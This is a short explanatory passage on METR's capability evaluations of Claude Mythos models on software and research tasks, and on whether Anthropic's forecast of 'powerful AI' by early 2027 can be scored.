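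METR's evaluations of the newest models suggest the same thing. Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

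In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", which must match Nobel laureates in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast precise enough to test, and argued that it probably wouldn't come true. AI has since solved mathematics problems that no Nobel laureate or Fields medalist had solved, so a reader who looks only at those results might score the forecast as correct. Whether AI matches laureates in most fields is much harder to score, and few benchmarks measure it.
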